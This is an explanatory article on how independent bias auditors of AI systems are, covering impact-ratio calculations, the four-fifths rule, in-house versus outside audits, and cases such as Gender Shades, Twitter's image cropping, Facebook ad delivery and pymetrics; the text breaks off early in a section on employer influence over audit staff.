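# The institutional independence of researchers who audit AI systems for bias

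## What is a bias audit, and when is the auditor independent?

A bias audit tests whether an AI system's errors or decisions differ between groups, such as sexes or races, and reports the result. Researchers have audited face recognition software, the scores courts use to predict reoffending, and the programs employers use to sort job applicants. Some researchers work for the company that built the system, or for a firm that company has hired. Others are academics, journalists, campaigners or public officials with no tie to the company. Their position affects what they can see, and it may affect what they look for and what they are free to report.

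### A hiring tool, worked through

Suppose an employer uses a program to score applicants and interviews those who score well. A hundred women and a hundred men apply, and the program passes 30 of the women and 50 of the men, so the selection rates are 30% and 50%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so for women it is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60.

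In the United States, the usual benchmark for this number is the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2000), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the top group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", a substantially lower chance of selection. The program fails this test because it passed fewer than the required 40 women. HR-Guide's *EEO*, a reference page on employment law, calls the test a rule of thumb for administrative convenience and says that courts have criticised it.

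One problem is that the ratio doesn't account for chance. If ten women and ten men had applied and the program had passed three women and five men, the ratio would again be 0.60, but an employer who drew eight names at random would pick three women or fewer about a third of the time. If 100 women and 100 men had applied for 80 places, 30 women and 50 men passing would give the same ratio, but a random draw would pick 30 women or fewer only roughly three times in a thousand. A ratio can also satisfy the rule when the gap is very unlikely to be luck. If a program passes 4,200 of 10,000 women and 5,000 of 10,000 men, the ratio is 0.84, which satisfies the rule, although chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

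The law gives another reason for caution about impact ratios. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids some practices that disadvantage one group more than others, even unintentionally ("disparate impact"), but an employer can defend a practice as serving a real need of the job. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a requirement to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude more women than men and is lawful only if business necessity justifies it. Writing about AI screeners in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, says the legal question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" An impact ratio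 gives an investigator reason to ask that question, but the investigator needs other evidence to answer it.

The legal standing of the four-fifths rule is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. The opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* then reported that a proposal to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House for review. According to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026), the commission voted 2–1 on 8 December to rescind them, which left liability under Title VII in place.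 TrustList is a minor outlet, and NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) does not mention the four-fifths rule. It covers another 2–1 vote that day, which ended the yearly collection of workforce data by race and sex. Auditors will still compute impact ratios because New York City's law on hiring tools requires them.

### What the auditor decides along the way

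The calculation was easy because the example specified which groups to compare, which applicants to count and what to measure about them. In a real audit, the auditor has to make these choices first.

An audit's result can depend on which groups the auditor compares. A second hypothetical program has fifty applicants from each of four groups: white men, white women, Black men and Black women. It passes 30 of the white men and 30 of the Black women, but 20 of the white women and 20 of the Black men. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00 between women and men, and also between Black and white applicants, but it falls to 0.67 when the auditor compares the four groups separately. Auditors call this four-way comparison intersectional. In a survey reported in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), 65% of respondents said they make such comparisons, but too few shared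 their work for anyone to check. Age, race or ethnicity, and sex were the only legally protected categories that more than half of respondents reported testing. Alex Vaughan, chief science officer of pymetrics, which sells candidate screening, told the researchers that clients have no legal duty to test for effects on very small groups, and that small samples are a real obstacle. Both points are fair, but the smallest groups still go untested.

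A bias audit could use data on the employer's current applicants, data on last year's applicants, or records that the auditor has made up. When Christo Wilson, Alan Mislove and others audited pymetrics, they examined its code and fed the system deliberately biased data. When O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a specialist firm, audited HireVue, a competitor of pymetrics, it read the company's documentation and interviewed people inside and outside the company. Both were called audits, but a buyer could not have used them to compare the two products.

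An audit's result also depends on the metric. Suppose that exactly 30 of the women and 50 of the men in the first program's pool could do the job, and that the program picked exactly those people. It made no mistakes, but its impact ratio is still 0.60. To bring the ratio to 1.00 with the same eighty places, the employer would have to interview ten women who could not do the job and turn away ten men who could. An auditor would therefore clear the program on error rates but flag it on selection rates. Error rates also depend on somebody's record of who "could do the job", and if that record consists of old managers' ratings, it may carry the managers' prejudices. The best-known audit of a criminal-justice tool compared error rates. In it, the news organisation ProPublica showed that risk scores sold by Northpointe wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white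 ones. "You can't be fair according to all metrics at the same time," Reid Blackman, head of the consultancy Virtue, told Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, so somebody has to make an ethical choice among them.

The last decision is what to publish. The same researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their work, but only seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results. Several cited client confidentiality. Yet 82% agreed in principle that at least some documentation should be public. HireVue drew criticism for misrepresenting the results of its audit and for putting the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

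The auditor's position matters because none of these choices is improper in itself. An auditor who wanted to please the maker of the second program could report sex and race separately, without falsifying any figures. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, raised the same worry in 2023 about the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of large platforms' "systemic risks". It argued that the standard is so broad that whoever conducts the audit can limit it to the issues that threaten them least.

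### Who the auditor works for

In an in-house audit, the company's own staff carry out the audit. In a hired audit, the company chooses and pays a separate organisation to do it. In an outside audit, the auditors are people the company does not employ, choose or pay.

Much of the literature uses the terms "first-party", "second-party" and "third-party" for these, and Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini reserve "third-party" for auditors with no contractual relationship to their target. Others use the term more loosely, so readers have to check who paid for a "third-party" audit. Pymetrics advertised the audit by Wilson and his colleagues as a "third-party audit", though the company had funded it and several of its employees had co-authored the paper. Members of the academic conference that had accepted the paper objected in an open letter. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*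 (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) also applies "third-party" to audits that the audited company pays for.

Who pays the auditor is only part of independence. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) examined auditing in older fields and found auditors compromised by their selection, payment or employment, auditors who struggled to get access, and findings hidden behind non-disclosure agreements. These problems can occur separately, so it helps to ask five questions about any audit. The usual answers follow.

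| | In-house audit | Hired audit | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | The company | The auditor, a funder or a public authority |
| Who pays? | The company, in salary | The company, in fees | A university, newsroom, foundation or public body |
| Who grants access? | The company | The company, by contract | Often nobody: the auditor works with what the public can reach |
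| Who controls publication? | The company | Often the company, through a confidentiality clause | Usually the auditor |
| Who can end the work? | The company | The company | The funder, or the company if it can cut off access |

In-house audits, in the left-hand column, can still find bias. In 2018 Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. In-house auditors also reported better access in the 2022 survey. None said they lacked necessary data or technical access, compared with 58% of hired auditors and 50% of outside ones. But outside auditors were freer to publish. Half said they always disclose their results, while in-house and hired auditors both reported being unable to do so. Each group had only a dozen or so people, so only the direction of these differences deserves any weight.

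*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) draws on African evaluation projects to define independence. An evaluation is independent under this definition when the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret their results and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power, model access, test data or funding. The definition also requires that evaluators have the practical capability to run and repeat their tests, and an institution stable enough to keep assessing over time. For example, a professor who may publish anything, but whose free credits for querying the model expire in June, is free from undue influence but lacks the capability and stability the definition requires.

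The mention of suppliers is a useful addition because most accounts of conflict of interest cover only the company under audit, whereas an auditor may also depend on a cloud provider that has its own reasons to stay on good terms with that company. Adan and colleagues are more lenient about money. They count a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. That is reasonable for a single audit, but a foundation that declines to renew a grant can end a programme as surely as an employer can, so the fifth question needs to be asked separately from the second.

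Ghanem and Al-Bander reject the idea that an auditor is either independent or not. Their protocol, which they wrote for AI agents that act with little supervision and not for bias audits in particular, grades control over the auditor from 0 to 3:

- 0: the system or its operators review themselves.
- 1: a second team reviews the system, within the same organisation and reporting line.
- 2: a separate organisation does so, which the audited company engages and pays.
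- 3: a regulator, insurer or other third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access.

They also grade whether the auditor and the audited system share components that would fail together, and whether anyone could have tampered with the evidence. The audit receives the lowest of the three grades. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator scores 0 if they rely on the company's unverified account of what its system did.

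The scale has no grade for some bias audits. ProPublica's reporters took no money from Northpointe, so their audit was not grade 2, but they also lacked the enforceable access that grade 3 requires. The top grade combines appointment, payment and access, and much outside research has only some of these. The scale also ranks the grades by assumption. In the accompanying numerical study, an in-house team reports 60% of the faults it catches, a hired firm 90% and an appointed auditor all of them. These figures are stated assumptions, not measurements, and the share of findings that hired auditors actually withhold, if any, is an empirical question.

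### Who does this work

The fullest account of the field is a 2022 scan by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations with some part in algorithmic auditing, sent a survey to contacts at every organisation, and interviewed leading figures. Only 56 of the 152 replies came from people who had taken part in an audit. Of these, 12 identified as in-house auditors, 16 as hired and 11 as outside, with more than one answer possible. Ninety of all the respondents were in the United States, and there was only one auditor each from Africa, Asia and South America. The researchers sought out professional auditors, so community groups that test systems in other ways hardly appear.

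These auditors described having no settled methods and little power. Only 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools. They ranked companies' unwillingness to be audited and the cost of an audit as the two biggest obstacles. Liz O'Sullivan, then head of the auditing firm Parity, said that many corporate legal teams believe they are safer not knowing how far their models discriminate. When an audit did go ahead, 65% of auditors had no commitment from the company to fix what they found within a set time, and 80% had at some point recommended changes that nobody carried out. Among all respondents, including those who were not auditors, 95% wanted the law to require audits. They disagreed about how much of the results companies should have to disclose, with 42% favouring the full code, method and outcomes and 39% favouring only key figures.

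No later count of similar breadth seems to exist, so the field's present size is unknown, but its direction is clearer. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes a market in "audits-as-a-service" that includes the big four accountancy and consulting firms as well as specialists. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) names traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital as the forces driving the field. In 2026 Ghanem and Al-Bander wrote that the audited company pays for most of the algorithmic auditing described as third-party, though they cite earlier literature for this and give no new count.

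## Why study bias from outside the company, and does it change anything?

Supporters of outside research often give several reasons for it together. These reasons need to be considered separately, because a company can answer one without answering the others.

### The arguments for outside research

When an employee finds that a product treats women worse than men, the finding costs her employer money, perhaps through a delayed launch or a lawsuit. This conflict of interest matters even if she is honest, because an audit involves many choices that she could defend either way. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues conducted ten interviews with AI developers. One interviewee at a for-profit company said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and that "it's something we downplay". They also said that evaluations often run only if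 they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews can't show how common this attitude is, but developers have little reason to invent it.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until a dispute over a research paper ended her time there in 2020. She told O'Brien of the Associated Press that drug companies "wouldn't be rewarded for not looking" for harms, whereas citizens have to prove that a technology company's product hurts them. She wants a law that puts the burden of proof on the company. Such a law would also improve in-house audits, so the conflict of interest alone is not a reason to keep researchers outside.

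Better incentives would not settle who chooses the questions, though, and this was one of Gebru's main reasons for founding the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after she left Google. She had seen that people in some places could not influence what technology companies did. In a lecture reported in Stanford HAI's *Timnit Gebru* (2022), she recalled hiring a Moroccan colleague who tried to interest people at Google in how his government used social media to harass citizens and journalists, but nothing changed. No one in this story suppressed a finding, but if a company decides that Morocco doesn't matter to it, the research that would produce findings never happens.

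DAIR pays people to study what affects their own communities. Raesetje Sefala, who grew up in a South African township, uses satellite images to trace the geography of apartheid. According to DAIR, its fellows also include a former Amazon delivery driver, an organiser of online gig workers and Meron Estefanos, a journalist who has negotiated the release of kidnapped refugees. Gebru also wants researchers to be free to conclude that a system should not exist. A standard bias audit can't reach that conclusion because it doesn't test whether the product should exist. Face recognition that identified everyone equally well would pass, even if the police used it to track refugees.

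Outsiders have narrow interests too. Reuel and colleagues found that outside evaluators concentrate on models from the United States, followed by Chinese ones, probably because these are the most popular. DAIR depends on donors, who have their own priorities. The argument for outside audits therefore supports having many institutions with different interests, not just one outside auditor.

Gebru's remaining reason is the freedom to publish. Research of this kind "must be willing to uncover the harms of AI without fear of persecution", she said in the same lecture. If a company acts on a private finding, its customers benefit, but regulators, the people the old version turned down, and competitors whose products share the fault learn nothing from it. Leaving the company removes its veto over publication, although a researcher who signs a data agreement may accept a new one.

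Independence also affects whether the public trusts an audit. Suppose a biased tool has an even chance of passing any one reasonable test, independent of its results on other tests. If the company's staff run three tests and publish the best result, the tool passes seven times in eight. Readers who can't see the other two tests can't tell this report from an honest one, so they have reason to discount both. They don't have that reason to doubt an outsider who gains nothing from a pass. But an outsider who wants a headline could run three tests on a fair tool and publish the worst result.

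Fixing the method in advance is one remedy for both kinds of selection. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) cites surveys of tax auditing in several countries, which suggest that a fixed and vetted method is among the best ways to make companies respect the results. In-house auditors can adopt a fixed method as easily as outsiders can, but readers still have to take the company's word that its staff followed it.

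### Shared blind spots

A further argument for outsiders doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Colleagues tend to overlook the same things, since they have read the same design documents and worked with the same data. Suppose auditor A misses a given fault with probability pA, auditor B misses it with probability pB, and r is the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss it is then

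pA·pB + r·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this relation to an AI system and an AI program that audits it, but it holds for any two reviewers. The first term is the chance that both miss the fault if their misses are unrelated. The second term accounts for any correlation between their misses. If each auditor misses a fifth of all faults, the first term is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16, so the chance that both miss a fault is 0.04 + 0.16r.

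| Correlation r | Chance that both miss a fault | Of 1,000 faults, A misses | Of those, B catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 200 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 200 | 80 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 200 | 0 |

A second auditor who thinks exactly like the first finds nothing new, however skilled, while one whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's finds four-fifths of the faults the first missed. Adding more auditors helps little if their mistakes are correlated. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the auditors' average miss rate varies more than that of two independent auditors, no matter how many are added.

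Outsiders don't necessarily have a low r. An academic and an in-house team who test a product on the same public benchmark will both miss whatever the benchmark omits. Some faults are also hard for anyone to find. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a classic software engineering experiment in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

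An outsider may also be worse at finding faults, and this can outweigh the benefit of a fresh perspective. Suppose the outsider can only send inputs to the system and look at the outputs, and so misses half of all faults, but these misses are uncorrelated with auditor A's. Both then miss 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 of the faults. If A instead works with a second in-house auditor who misses a fifth of faults, and their misses have correlation r, both miss 0.04 + 0.16r, which is less than 0.10 when r is below 0.375. The better choice therefore depends on miss rates and correlations that nobody seems to have measured for bias audits.

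The formula leaves out several other things. It counts a fault as caught even if the auditor who finds it keeps quiet. It ignores false alarms, although an auditor could reach a miss rate of zero by flagging everything. It also covers only faults that somebody is looking for. If neither auditor thinks to compare Black women with white men, both will miss a gap between those groups, regardless of who employs them.

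### The case for working inside

Brookings' *If not AI ethicists like Timnit Gebru* makes the case for ethics staff inside companies. These staff can use the company's data and models that cost millions of dollars to train, and can find out what would happen if the company changed an algorithm. The article's example is the suspicion that YouTube's recommendations led viewers towards more extreme political content. Outside researchers could record what YouTube recommended, but they couldn't account for personal viewing histories or see whether people followed the recommendations. When outsiders publish criticism, companies typically reply that the method was flawed, and tend not to mention that nobody could improve it without the company's help.

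Staff with access to both the database and senior executives can overcome that reply. Google and Facebook donate to Brookings, but its article hardly defends either company. Gebru's departure prompted the article, which concedes that companies may not let such staff hold them to account.

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google and who included Gebru, wrote the most detailed plan for using these advantages. Their framework has five stages, and an in-house team goes through them before the product is launched:

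- Scoping: the auditors review what the product is for and whom it might harm.
- Mapping: they establish who is building it, interview the engineers and list the ways it could fail.
- Artifact collection: they gather the documents on the data and the model, and ask for any that are missing.
- Testing: they try to make the system fail, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
- Reflection: they compare the results with the company's ethical principles and agree on repairs, or advise against launching.

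The framework includes two hypothetical clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, and the auditors find that the booth works badly for some groups. The remedy might be more varied training data and a smile trigger that customers can switch off. The other client wants software to screen reports of child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death. That audit might end in the project's cancellation. Outside auditors could not have prevented the harm in either example, because they would have had nothing to test until the product was in use.

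The plan has two gaps that matter for independence. The auditors judge the product against the company's own principles, and Raji and colleagues leave open how a company decides which products to audit, so it could follow all five stages without ever applying them to its highest-earning product. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest with the target of the audit". They add that in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, internal audits are only one of several required checks.

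Twitter's study of its image cropping is a good example of in-house work on a real product. The site used a model to predict which point in a photograph people would look at first, and cropped the preview around that point. In September 2020 users complained that the cropping favored white faces over Black ones. Twitter had tested the model before launch, and Revolt's *Twitter reveals image-cropping algorithm was biased toward white people and women* (2021) quotes the company as saying it had found no evidence of racial or gender bias. But Twitter had never published the test, an omission it called "an oversight" in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*.

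Three of its researchers, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, then ran a larger test, described in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They placed photographs of two celebrities side by side and recorded which face the model chose. They ran 10,000 pairings for each pair of groups. The model chose women more often than men and, by a smaller margin, white people more often than Black people. It chose a white woman over a Black man 63.5% of the time. Reuters' *Twitter finds its AI tends to crop out Black people, men* (2021) reported overall differences from parity of 8% in favour of women and 4% in favour of white people.

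The researchers also looked for a cause, and their position helped because they could read the model's score for every part of a photograph, whereas users saw only the finished crop. When they scored each photograph separately before comparing the two, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. They suspected that contrast was the cause, since most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. This would also explain why the model had favoured Black faces in one user's earlier experiment, which ran 92 trials with faces on a white background. They called the explanation speculative, but an outsider with only that experiment would have drawn the opposite conclusion about which group the model favoured.

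Yee and colleagues then argued that equal cropping rates would not solve the problem, because people should decide how their own pictures appear. They advised the company to drop the model. The company largely did so, according to KRDO's *Twitter says its image-cropping algorithm was biased, so it’s ditching it*. It also released the code so that others could check the analysis.

This is as strong a case for in-house research as the public record offers, but it began with complaints from users. Before launch, staff had tested the model by comparing white faces with Black ones and men with women, and had seen nothing wrong. Sasha Costanza-Chock, an outside researcher, called Twitter's openness a step forward. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Behind the scenes* (2021), Costanza-Chock argued that companies need internal bias teams as well, but Twitter cut its own in 2022.

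### Face recognition: what changed after Gender Shades

The best-known outside audit in the field is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, then a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and used them to test programs sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

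Even this audit was only partly external. According to Stanford HAI, Gebru was a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft when she did this work, so one of the two auditors worked for one of the three companies being audited. Microsoft did not stop the publication.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The error rates for darker-skinned women were as follows:

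| Company | First audit (2017 test) | Follow-up (August 2018 test) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months of its publication. The new versions' overall error rates were 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points lower.

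Amazon and Kairos faced no public criticism and still had high error rates, which is evidence against the idea that the named companies improved only because face analysis was improving everywhere. But the two are an imperfect control group, because nobody had tested them in 2017 and they may have improved from something even worse. There were also only five companies, and the auditors had not assigned them at random. The named companies knew which kind of test they had failed and could have tuned their products to pass it, which would not guarantee better results on badly lit photographs from a street camera. The timing and the size of the gap still make it likely that the publicity caused the repairs. I am much less sure that ordinary users saw an improvement as large as the one in the table.

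Amazon rejected the findings. It said the researchers had tested an outdated version, and had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as sex, while police use facial recognition, which matches a face to an identity. The two features do differ, but that didn't answer the finding about facial analysis, which Amazon was selling. Amazon added that its own test of face matching had produced no false matches. This fits the pattern Brookings described, in which a company disputes an outsider's method and responds with its own test.

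In June 2020 Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition for a year, and later extended the ban. IBM left the general face recognition business the same month, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a federal law regulated it. Brookings credits the work of Gebru and Buolamwini with prompting moratoriums. The audits had given critics their evidence, but had not been enough on their own. The three companies acted within days of one another, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd and more than a year after the follow-up audit. Raji and Buolamwini returned to their study in *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (2023) and wrote that "we struggle to understand the real-world impact of these audits".

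### Facebook's advertisements: from audit to court order

The audits of Facebook's advertising took longer to have an effect, but they eventually led to a legal obligation. In 2016, ProPublica reporters bought a housing advertisement on Facebook and excluded users whom the company had labelled as having an African American, Asian American or Hispanic "ethnic affinity". Facebook approved the advertisement, although federal law forbids housing advertisements that discriminate by race. The company promised to prevent such advertisements, but approved more when ProPublica repeated the test in 2017. Civil rights groups sued, and in a March 2019 settlement Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, sex or postcode.

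That settlement restricted what advertisers could choose. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, examined how Facebook's own software decided who in the chosen audience would see an advertisement. Although they bought job advertisements with identical target audiences, those for lumber work reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashiers one that was 85% female, and those for taxi companies one that was 75% Black.

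Facebook could reply that people differ in the jobs they want or are qualified for. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann (2021) controlled for qualifications by pairing jobs with the same requirements. Driving for Domino's and Instacart takes similar skills, but most Domino's drivers were men and most Instacart drivers were women. Facebook delivered the two advertisements to audiences with different proportions of women, while LinkedIn did not when tested in the same way. The comparison shows that a large platform could deliver job advertisements without this skew.

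In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over housing advertisements and settled the case the same day. Meta paid about $115,000, the maximum penalty under the housing law. It also agreed to build a system to bring the audience that saw a housing advertisement closer to the audience eligible to see it. The department and Meta chose an outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, to verify the results. By the end of 2023, among advertisements shown more than 300 times, the gap between the two audiences had to be 10% or less by sex for 91.7% of advertisements, and by estimated race for 81.0%.

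ProPublica's tests probably started the process that led to the binding change, since the lawsuits concerned the practice its reporters had exposed. The academic audits of ad delivery are less likely to have caused it. The federal housing department charged Facebook on 28 March 2019, alleging that its delivery software could discriminate even when the advertiser did not. Ali and colleagues posted their study a few days later, so it could not have prompted the charge, but it gave the government public evidence for an allegation that Facebook was contesting. The change came from an agency that could sue under a law that already covered housing advertisements. *Gender Shades* had no such law to support it, so the companies it named could decide how much to fix.

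Outside researchers also checked the remedy. Imana, Korolova and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found that Meta's new system reduced the gaps between groups but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a given budget showed the advertisement to fewer people. The settlement allowed this because its terms measured how often an advertisement appeared, not how many people saw it. The terms also allowed Meta to close a gap by showing an advertisement to fewer men without showing it to any more women. The outside researchers asked whether the targets were the right ones, whereas a reviewer assigned to check compliance could have accurately reported that Meta had met them all.

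### Company reports and outside audits since 2025

Reuel and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison of what companies and outsiders report. They collected 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each for detail on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, and 3 meant enough detail for a reader to understand and interpret the result. Company reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

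That gap is probably too large. The sample included company reports whether or not they evaluated anything, but it included most outside papers because a search for evaluations on one of the topics had found them. A paper on bias in language models is unlikely to score 0 for bias. The scores also measure how fully an evaluation was reported, so a bad test can score well if it is described in detail. Reuel and colleagues disclose that some members of the research coalition had worked on models in the sample.

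The trend within company reports doesn't have the same selection problem. Meta reported its bias evaluations in detail for its early language models, up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release. Reporting by Google and Anthropic declined similarly. Across all developers, the average score for bias reporting fell from 0.94 in the first quarter of 2024 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025. It rose to 1.09 in the third quarter, but only eleven models came out then, so the recovery may not last.

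In late 2025, companies published new work on another kind of bias, political bias. OpenAI tested ChatGPT with about 500 prompts on political topics and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of its answers in actual use showed signs of political bias. Anthropic gave its Claude models 1,350 pairs of requests that took opposite political sides. It scored its two leading models at 94% and 95% for even-handedness, OpenAI's GPT-5 at 89%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97%. These tests compare political viewpoints, whereas bias audits usually compare groups such as sexes or races. Their timing suggests that government purchasing rules can prompt companies to measure bias, since President Trump had ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that met a standard of ideological neutrality.

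Both companies used their own models to grade the answers, which brings back the problem of shared blind spots. A model may fail to flag a slant that it would have produced itself. Anthropic compared its grades with those from GPT-5, found broad agreement, and released the test for others to run. These steps are a better safeguard than relying only on a grader from the same family, but not a complete one. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were together worth only about two independent votes.

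The most detailed evidence on sex and race bias in language models used for hiring still comes from outside the companies that build them. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, used three models to match résumés to job descriptions and varied only the names. The models favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and female-associated names in 11.1%. Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had five chatbot models score about 361,000 invented résumés. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower.

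The two studies found similar results for Black men but different results for women. They tested different kinds of model on different tasks, so both may be right. Employers and regulators face a difficulty because neither study covers a system that a named employer uses with its own instructions and applicants. Outsiders can test a model that anyone can query, but they can rarely see what a company has built with it.

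Bommasani, Bana and colleagues did study a system in use for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026). It belonged to pymetrics, the screening company whose paid audit had drawn an open letter of protest. The system scored applicants on how they played a set of online games and did not use a language model. The company gave the researchers records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics's own researchers had already published an analysis of selection rates and found no differences that would prompt scrutiny under American employment law.

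When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, they got a similar result. The tool recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. They also calculated the ratio for each position, because American guidelines apply to particular jobs. Of the positions with enough data to test, 10.6% had an impact ratio for Black applicants below 0.8 and a gap too large to attribute to chance. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains that a tool can look fair on average even if it often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and seldom for finance jobs.

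This is the clearest available example of how an outsider's choice of method can change the result of an audit. It doesn't prove that any employer broke the law or that the company's researchers pooled the data to hide anything. The worked example in New York City's rules for auditing hiring tools appears to pool data in the same way.

Outside researchers also have an audience to please. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for chance findings from testing hundreds of positions, which lowered the share with adverse impact on Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. They were less careful in their public summary, which says that such tools "increase racial bias". Their study could not show an increase because it had no matching group of human recruiters for comparison.

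The study also supports part of the case for insiders. Stanford University (2026) reports that the researchers don't yet know why the tools are biased, and they could not see how pymetrics had developed its models. Twitter's staff could take their own model apart to look for a cause.

All of this depended on the company's consent. The agreement barred pymetrics from editing, restricting or vetoing the research, but it expired at the end of 2025, and no law had required the company to sign it. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their findings will discourage other companies from sharing data voluntarily, and know of no workable way to get such data from any other vendor.

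## How can an employer influence its own ethics and audit staff?

The agreement behind the pymetrics study barred the company from editing or vetoing the research. An employee who audits her own company's products usually has no such agreement. Her employer decides which products she examines, when she joins a project, whether anyone must follow her advice and what she may publish. It also chooses her manager, controls her promotion and writes her contract. Each of these powers can affect what the public learns about bias, even if nobody asks her to change her results.

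### Three rounds of interviews and a review

Most of the evidence on these powers comes from interviews with people who work under them. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, finding participants through other participants' recommendations. Twenty-one worked in the United States. All did some work on responsible AI, the industry's usual name for efforts to find and reduce the social harms of AI products. Fourteen worked on it alone, and 11 volunteered on top of their official jobs. Most described employers that acted only under outside pressure. Some got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica found out.

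*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former responsible AI staff at technology companies. Interviewees said that launch dates took priority over ethical concerns, that companies rewarded measurable results while the results of ethics work were hard to quantify, and that frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships staff relied on. Staff who objected anyway put their careers at some risk.

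For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer spoke to 26 US-based people at eight technology companies between February and July 2023. Some of the companies already had formal reviews before each launch, but staff still had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies and is the broadest and most recent account. Before about 2022, in-house fairness testing mostly depended on individual enthusiasts or followed a public scandal. Studies since 2023 describe more established procedures. Yet more than 120 of these studies reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. These findings are compatible because a company can run more tests without giving the testers more power.

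### Which products staff examine

Suppose a company has ten products and enough staff to audit four. If managers choose the four least likely to cause trouble, every report can be accurate and the company's record will still look better than it should.

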